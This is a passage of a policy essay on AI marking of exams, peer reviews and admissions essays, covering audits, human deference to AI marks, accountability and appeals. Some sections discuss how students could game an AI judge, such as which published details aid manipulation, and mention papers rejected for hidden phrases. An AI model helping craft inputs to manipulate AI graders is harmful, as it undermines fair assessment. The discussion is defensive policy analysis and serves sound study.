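The audits compare how often a tool favours people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's *impact ratio* is 45/50, or 0.9. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, though the city's law sets no minimum.

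For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for these reports over about 18 months and found 44, containing 116 audits. The reports covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. This doesn't prove that the other companies broke the law, because employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether it applies to their software (*Null Compliance*, 2024).

Many of the audits also had serious weaknesses. Some used invented applicants with randomly generated scores, so their results didn't measure how the tool treated real people. An employer could rely on data pooled from other companies, even if none of it came from its own applicants. Without version numbers, the researchers often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between annual audits. Some employers or auditors replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address.

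Missing data caused a further problem. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. In the example, suppose another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and none advanced, the women's rate would fall to 45 out of 140, or 32%, and their impact ratio to 0.64. In this worst case, 70% of the impact ratios that the researchers could test in this way might have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely because it assigns all the missing applicants to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

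Published audits may also look better than unpublished ones. An early study found 14 audit reports among 267 employers, and most reports showed no problem by the usual threshold. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers suspected that employers were withholding bad results. A company's lawyers might think breaking the audit law is less risky than publishing evidence that could support a discrimination lawsuit.

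The city did little to correct this. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that city officials had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17.

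Gerchick and colleagues recommend that companies submit their audits to a public register, in a standard format with version numbers, and keep old audits available. This would be easier for exams than for hiring, because a regulator such as Ofqual already knows which exam boards exist, and the boards hold all the scripts and marks.

### Who should carry out the audit

People who build a system know it best, but they also have reasons to find that it works. The Texas evaluation tested Cambium's engine using Cambium's own procedures, although another company, Pearson, supplied data on the human scoring. The team that built AAAI's reviewing system also designed the test of its accuracy, and Christodoulou and Wheadon run the company whose judges they assess. These results may well be right, but an institution should not rely only on evidence from a system's developers.

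Hiring an outside firm does not by itself solve the problem, because a firm that often fails its clients may lose business if those clients choose and pay their auditors. Three firms produced over half of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found in New York. One auditor gave tools "pass" verdicts even when the sex or race of most applicants was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A regulator could instead choose the auditor, charge the exam board for the work and publish the report whatever the result.

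Outside auditors can't repeat a test if they see only the final marks. They also need the logs, anonymised essays and a way to run the exact version that the board used. The board's own staff can re-mark random samples and run the daily seeds. Outsiders can check some of that work and carry out the adversarial tests, because people who did not design the system are more likely to try something its designers never considered.

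### How much to publish

A student who wants to challenge a mark needs to know how the judge reached it. The same information can help other students game the judge, though some details help one group much more than the other.

| Detail | Use to someone challenging a mark | Use to someone gaming the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric or mark scheme | High, because it states what should earn marks | Low if the judge applies it well |
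| Model and version | Some, because the student can look up known faults | Some, because the student can practise on the same model |
| Exact prompt | Some, if it contains a mistake or an unfair instruction | High, because the student can tailor an essay to it |
| Audit results | High, especially errors that affect particular groups | Low if they leave out working tricks |
| Tricks that still work | Low for most students | Very high |

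AAAI named its model and summarised every prompt but withheld the exact wording to make manipulation harder. The summaries alone could help an author challenge a review. For example, they show that AAAI told the model to ignore preprints when comparing a paper with related work. An author whose field publishes its newest results as preprints could point out that the review had missed the most relevant comparison.

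Keeping the judge's prompt secret gives only limited protection. Someone could write a similar prompt from AAAI's summaries, and tricks that work on one model often work on others. The exact prompt may also leak, so auditors should run their adversarial tests as if the attacker had it.

An exam board could publish the rubric, the model's name and the full audit results before students see their marks. Auditors and the people who decide appeals would also see the exact prompt. The board could publish the old prompt after replacing it, though this would help people game the grading if the new prompt was similar. It should withhold tricks that still work until it has fixed the weaknesses they exploit, but only up to a set deadline, so that it can't use secrecy to avoid fixing them.

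Unlimited access to the judge may be more dangerous than a published prompt, because students could test draft after draft on it. The board can limit access to its own system. But if the judge is a commercial model with a public rubric, students can run much the same test at home, even without the prompt.

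## Who answers for a wrong judgement and how it is challenged

Most policies hold the person who signs a review or mark responsible for all of it, whatever a model contributed. The rule is easy to understand and stops people from blaming the software, but it assumes that the signer would normally notice a mistake. Researchers have started to test that assumption.

### Do teachers correct a wrong mark?

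For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, a list showing which were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was wrong in both versions of the exercise. One version had four correct answers and deserved 8, while the other had only one and deserved 2. The researchers told each teacher that either a colleague or an AI system, chosen at random, had given the mark, then asked what mark the teacher would give.

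| The mark of 5 was | Average remaining error, colleague's mark | Average remaining error, AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Three points too low | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Three points too high | 1.9 | 1.8 |

A teacher who accepted the 5 would have left an error of three points. On average, about half of the error remained when the mark was too low and more than half when it was too high, although the list made the right mark easy to work out. The source of the mark mattered much less. When the mark was too low, the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.3 points (22%) after adjustment for differences between the teachers; the unadjusted difference was 0.2 points (about 14%). When the mark was too high, the label made no significant difference.

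Dickinson concludes in Wonkhe that teachers defer to AI in the direction that hurts students. This is true of the extra effect of labelling a mark as AI-generated. But teachers left more of the generous error uncorrected than of the harsh one, whoever had supposedly given the mark, perhaps because they dislike giving anyone 2 out of 10. The experiment had no group without a suggested mark, so it can't show how much of the remaining error came from the suggestion itself.

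The label affected the teachers even though they tended to distrust AI. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0 on a scale from −5 to 5. The label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of these differences between groups are uncertain, but they give a university no reason to assume that its most enthusiastic AI users will be its best checkers.

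Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they thought the system was competent and accountable. This explanation is doubtful, because teachers rated human graders more able than AI graders in both versions. Real marking also differs from the experiment. An essay has no list of correct answers, which probably makes a wrong mark harder to spot, but a teacher may take more care when a real pupil's grade is at stake.

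### How reviewers rate their own checking

In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 83.7% of reviewers who used models at ICML 2026 said they had read and verified the model's output very or extremely carefully, and 82.6% said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews. The other 17.4% did not say this, although ICML held them responsible for every word.

The survey excluded reviewers whom the organisers had caught breaking the ban, and people seldom describe themselves as careless. Most respondents may still have been sincere. A Greek teacher who raised a mark from 5 to 6.5 could honestly report having checked it carefully and still leave the pupil a point and a half short. One ICML reviewer admitted to not feeling that they "completely own" their review, although they were fully responsible for it.

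### Judging first, having time and giving reasons

The Greek experiment did not vary three things an institution could change: whether people judge the work before seeing the model's mark, how long they have, and whether they must give reasons.

The argument for judging first is mostly logical, since a mark that an examiner records before seeing the model's cannot have been influenced by it. Ofqual's working paper, as quoted by Wonkhe, warns that people may be worse at checking a mark than at giving one, and that some procedures let them "omit the thinking required by the original task". An examiner who marks first has to do that thinking, though they may still defer to the model's mark once they see it.

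A reviewer can check only as much as time allows. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, imagines a lecturer who has to read 50 essays of 1,500 words and write 200 words of feedback on each. Reading all 75,000 words at 240 words a minute would take more than five hours, not counting the writing. If the university allows one hour because a model has drafted the marks, the lecturer can read only about a fifth of the text, even if told to be careful.

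The effect of showing teachers a model's reasons is less predictable. A teacher may spot a bad reason, or may find a wrong mark more convincing because it comes with an explanation. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, a registered trial, compares teachers who receive no AI grade, an AI grade alone, or an AI grade with a short rationale. Some of the AI grades are deliberately wrong, so the trial can test whether explanations help teachers reject wrong grades while accepting correct ones. The trial also has the comparison group that the Greek experiment lacked.

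This trial does not test whether it helps to require the human to give reasons. Such a requirement would probably work best if the person had to write the reasons before seeing the model's output and refer to something specific in the work. Someone who justifies a mark after seeing the output can copy the model's justification.

### Virginia Tech's essay readers

Virginia Tech, a public university in the United States, used to have two people score each admissions essay on a 12-point scale, and a third stepped in if their scores differed by more than four points. According to its *FAQs* (2025), one person and one model have scored each essay since the 2025–26 admissions cycle, and a second person reads it if the two scores differ by more than two points. Admissions staff make all the final decisions.

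Each applicant writes four short essays, and the university received 57,622 applications the year before the change. A human reader averages two minutes per essay, according to *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025). Removing one reading of every essay would therefore save about 7,700 hours, close to the "at least 8,000" that the university's head of enrolment gave.

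The narrower limit reduces this saving. If the differences between the two scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, the scores would differ by more than four points on about 2% of essays and by more than two points on about 21%. The extra readings would take roughly 1,600 hours. That would still save a little over 6,000 hours, and every essay would get at least one human reading.

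The arrangement forces independent judgement only if readers cannot see the model's score before they enter their own. Virginia Tech (2025) describes the model as confirming the reader's score but does not explain what readers see, or when. Readers might also learn that middling scores rarely trigger a second reading and start to favour them. The university could check for this by comparing the spread of readers' scores before and after the change.

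The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill uses AI programs to provide "data points" about applicants' essays and transcripts, and trained people evaluate each application. If those people see the data before they read the essay, they start from the model's assessment. Applicants and parents complained when the student newspaper revealed in January 2025 that AI was evaluating applicants' grammar and writing style.

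| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model marks and a person approves | Saves the most time | The person may be pulled towards a wrong mark |
| A person records a mark, then sees the model's | Leaves proof of an independent judgement | The person may change a correct mark |
| Both mark separately and another person reads the work if they differ | Can catch either one's mistakes | Misses mistakes that both make |

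### Signer, institution and supplier

The person who signs a review can answer for what a careful reader of that paper would have noticed. But they cannot see a pattern across 10,000 other judgements, and they usually did not choose the model or decide how many cases to handle. If the signer were solely responsible, nobody would answer for those choices.

| What went wrong | Who could best have prevented it |
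|---|---|
| A reviewer signs a criticism that the paper plainly contradicts | The reviewer |
| Lecturers approve bad marks because they have a minute per essay | The university |
| The model receives a mark scheme with an error in it | The exam board |
| The supplier changes the model without notice and it misreads some essays | The supplier, or the board if its routine tests should have caught the change |

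A shared workload or a faulty tool does not excuse someone who signed without reading. A university also should not be able to buy a grading tool, encourage its staff to use it and then blame the lecturer who did. Copeland points out that companies already advertise AI grading tools built into the software that universities use to run courses.

The student normally has no contract with the supplier, so it makes sense for the institution to correct the mark first and recover the cost from the supplier afterwards. Older scoring errors suggest suppliers may not pay much. In 2006 Connecticut withheld $80,000 from the testing company Harcourt after it gave wrong scores to 355 students (Education Week, 2006). That was about 3% of the $2.8 million the state was paying, or about $225 for each affected student.

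Minnesota was more lenient after a far larger mistake in 2000. Because of a contractor's error, more than 47,000 students received wrong mathematics scores, and 7,930 of them were told they had failed when they had passed. The state still extended the company's contract by a year (Bowman, 2000, *Minn. Extends Testing Contract Despite Scoring Mistakes*). An exam board that buys a model judge should settle in the contract who pays for re-marking, because it may have little choice of supplier after an error.

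### Punishing a reviewer's co-authors

If a reviewer or area chair neglects their duties, ICML may reject every paper on which they are an author, regardless of merit. Neglect includes breaking the policy on language models and submitting low-quality reviews. The penalty for low-quality reviews fits a rule that holds people responsible for the reviews they submit, because it applies however they produced them.

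The penalty also falls on the reviewer's co-authors. ICML 2026 had 76,159 authors and 24,661 submissions, so the average paper had at least three authors. If the 497 papers that the organisers rejected over hidden-phrase violations were typical, they listed at least 1,500 names in total. Assuming one offender per paper, about 1,000 of those names were the offenders' co-authors.

The best defence of this penalty is that a paper is considered on the condition that its reciprocal reviewer does the assigned reviews. Co-authors benefit from that work, so they arguably cannot expect a decision when the reviewer cheats. This justifies rejecting the paper tied to the reviewing duty, but not the reviewer's other papers, whose co-authors may have met their own obligations.

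Co-authors also had no proper way to prevent the violation. ICML requires reviewers to keep everything about the papers they review confidential, so a co-author who asked to see the reviews would be asking the reviewer to break the rules. A doctoral student could lose a year's main publication because of a supervisor's conduct that the student was not allowed to check.

Some respondents to Kim and colleagues suggested banning offenders from reviewing or submitting for several years. A ban also affects collaborators, but they can find out about it before they start a paper together. This seems fairer than rejecting finished work, and a ban would reach offenders who have no paper under review. ICML already keeps a list of violators that other conferences can request. A permanent list needs a good appeals process, but ICML's ethics policy only names the people who investigate and describes no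 way to appeal their decision.

### Academic judgement

Students in England and Wales cannot ask the Office of the Independent Adjudicator to overturn a matter of academic judgement. The courts have taken much the same position and called any view of their own on what mark a student deserves "jejune and inappropriate". The adjudicator's draft new rules describe academic judgement as a decision that only someone with the appropriate expertise can make.

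Dickinson argues in Wonkhe that a student can dispute whether an academic judged the essay. The more time a university saves by having a model assess the essay, the weaker its claim that the mark is an academic's judgement.

This argument seems sound for marks that someone approved with barely a look, but universities would lose less than the phrase "get out of jail free card" in Dickinson's title suggests. The adjudicator would still not choose a mark. If it found that nobody had judged the essay, the natural remedy would be to have the university get a person to mark it properly. That would take perhaps half an hour for one student, but if the university had marked a whole year group in the same way, every student in it would have the same complaint.

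### Appealing against a model's mark

Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, told a committee of MPs in January 2026 that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker. He also said students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, according to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026).

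Appeals against a model's marks are likely to be difficult to handle. When a school in England challenges a mark now, a reviewer checks another examiner's marking for mistakes. If a model gave the mark, there is no examiner's judgement to review, and the reviewer may be the first person to judge the answer. Exam boards would then do part of the original marking at the appeal stage, with whatever examiners they had kept. Running the model again would not help much, because it would probably repeat any systematic error.

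People appeal mostly against marks they think are too low, the situation in which the Greek teachers deferred more to AI than to a colleague. Whoever handles an appeal should therefore mark the work without seeing the model's mark or knowing that a model gave it.

Appeals also depend on who knows about them. In Texas, requests to rescore written answers in the state's reading tests rose from 2,758 in 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Allison Matney, who directs a Texas centre on school accountability, attributes the rise to school leaders hearing about automated scoring from each other and the media (quoted in Menchaca). Rescoring raised 13,300 scores in 2026. If districts had made only as many requests that year as in 2024, at least 10,500 of those scores would not have changed.

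San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that some of those increases reflect ordinary disagreement between scorers, and that changes affected less than 0.5% of all written answers in the reading tests. But this low figure does not show that the other scores were right, because nobody asked for most of those answers to be rescored. About 3.2 million students took the tests, so even 64,489 requests would cover only about 2% of them.

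### How the Massachusetts errors came to light

A single complaint helped uncover faulty essay scores in Massachusetts in 2025. The state sends preliminary scores to school districts before the final results and gives them time to report problems. In mid-July, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some scores did not match the pupils' essays and told the principal and district leaders.

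Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, looked at three essays. One was misscored by one point, another by two, and the third was the essay that received 0 out of 7 but deserved a 6. The district told the state, and the state's contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays. The state said the problem was resolved by early August.

The state told Boston.com that the fault affected 145 districts, with an average of one or two students in each. That average does not match the other figures, because 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district. Either number is small enough that a district's staff could easily have missed the wrong scores or blamed them on a harsh scorer. Lowell's complaint led to corrections in other districts that might never have noticed the problem.

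The state depended on a teacher who knew the pupils' writing and had time to compare it with the scores. A conference author can similarly recognise a review that is plainly wrong. A student who receives only a final grade, weeks after the exam and without the script, has much less information for spotting a mistake.

### One fault, many scripts

Appeals are a fairly good way to discover a fault that affects many students, but they leave most of the wrong marks in place if the board corrects only those that students challenge. Suppose a fault lowers the marks of 1,400 students, and each has a one in a thousand chance of noticing and appealing. The chance that at least one appeals is 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 75%. But on average only 1.4 of them would appeal, so nearly all 1,400 would keep the wrong mark.

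When a human examiner makes a mistake, the board can often treat it as a single lapse or check that examiner's other scripts. When a model makes a mistake, the board should first ask what feature of the script caused it and whether other scripts share that feature. It can test a suspected feature by rerunning the script without it, then use its logs to find other affected scripts. Everyone affected should get a correction, including those who never complained. If the board can't identify the cause, it may have to re-mark every script.

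After scoring errors on the October 2005 SAT, an American university entrance test, the testing company Pearson rescanned all 495,000 answer sheets (Education Week, 2006). Pearson thought damp might have made the paper expand, which could have affected any sheet.

In a more recent example from 2026, Texas had subject experts review short typed answers that did not fit the original scoring rules, such as "ferst" for "first". The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that the review covered more than 1.6 million exams and that about 27,200 students gained credit. None of them had to appeal. The state's automated engine for longer answers had not scored these responses, but the same approach of correcting the rule and applying the correction to everyone would suit a fault in a model.

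The Texas agency estimates that scoring every essay by hand would add $15 million to $20 million a year, or roughly $5 to $6 per student who took the reading tests. A board that saves money on this scale by using a model should set some of it aside to pay for a full human re-marking if the model fails.

A mass review will also find marks that are too high, and nobody appeals against those. Texas lowered no scores in its 2026 review. This spares students who have already made plans, but if universities have a fixed number of places, one applicant's undeserved grade can deprive another of a place. A sensible compromise is to correct errors in both directions before results come out and only raise marks afterwards. This makes early checks much more valuable. In Minnesota, 54 final-year school students had been wrongly denied diplomas by the time officials found the error.

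An institution can review every affected case only if it knows which cases a model was used on. AAAI ran its own system and saved every stage, so it could have traced a fault through all 22,977 papers. If reviewers secretly use private chatbots, a conference that learns of a serious fault in a popular model has no way to find the reviews it affected.
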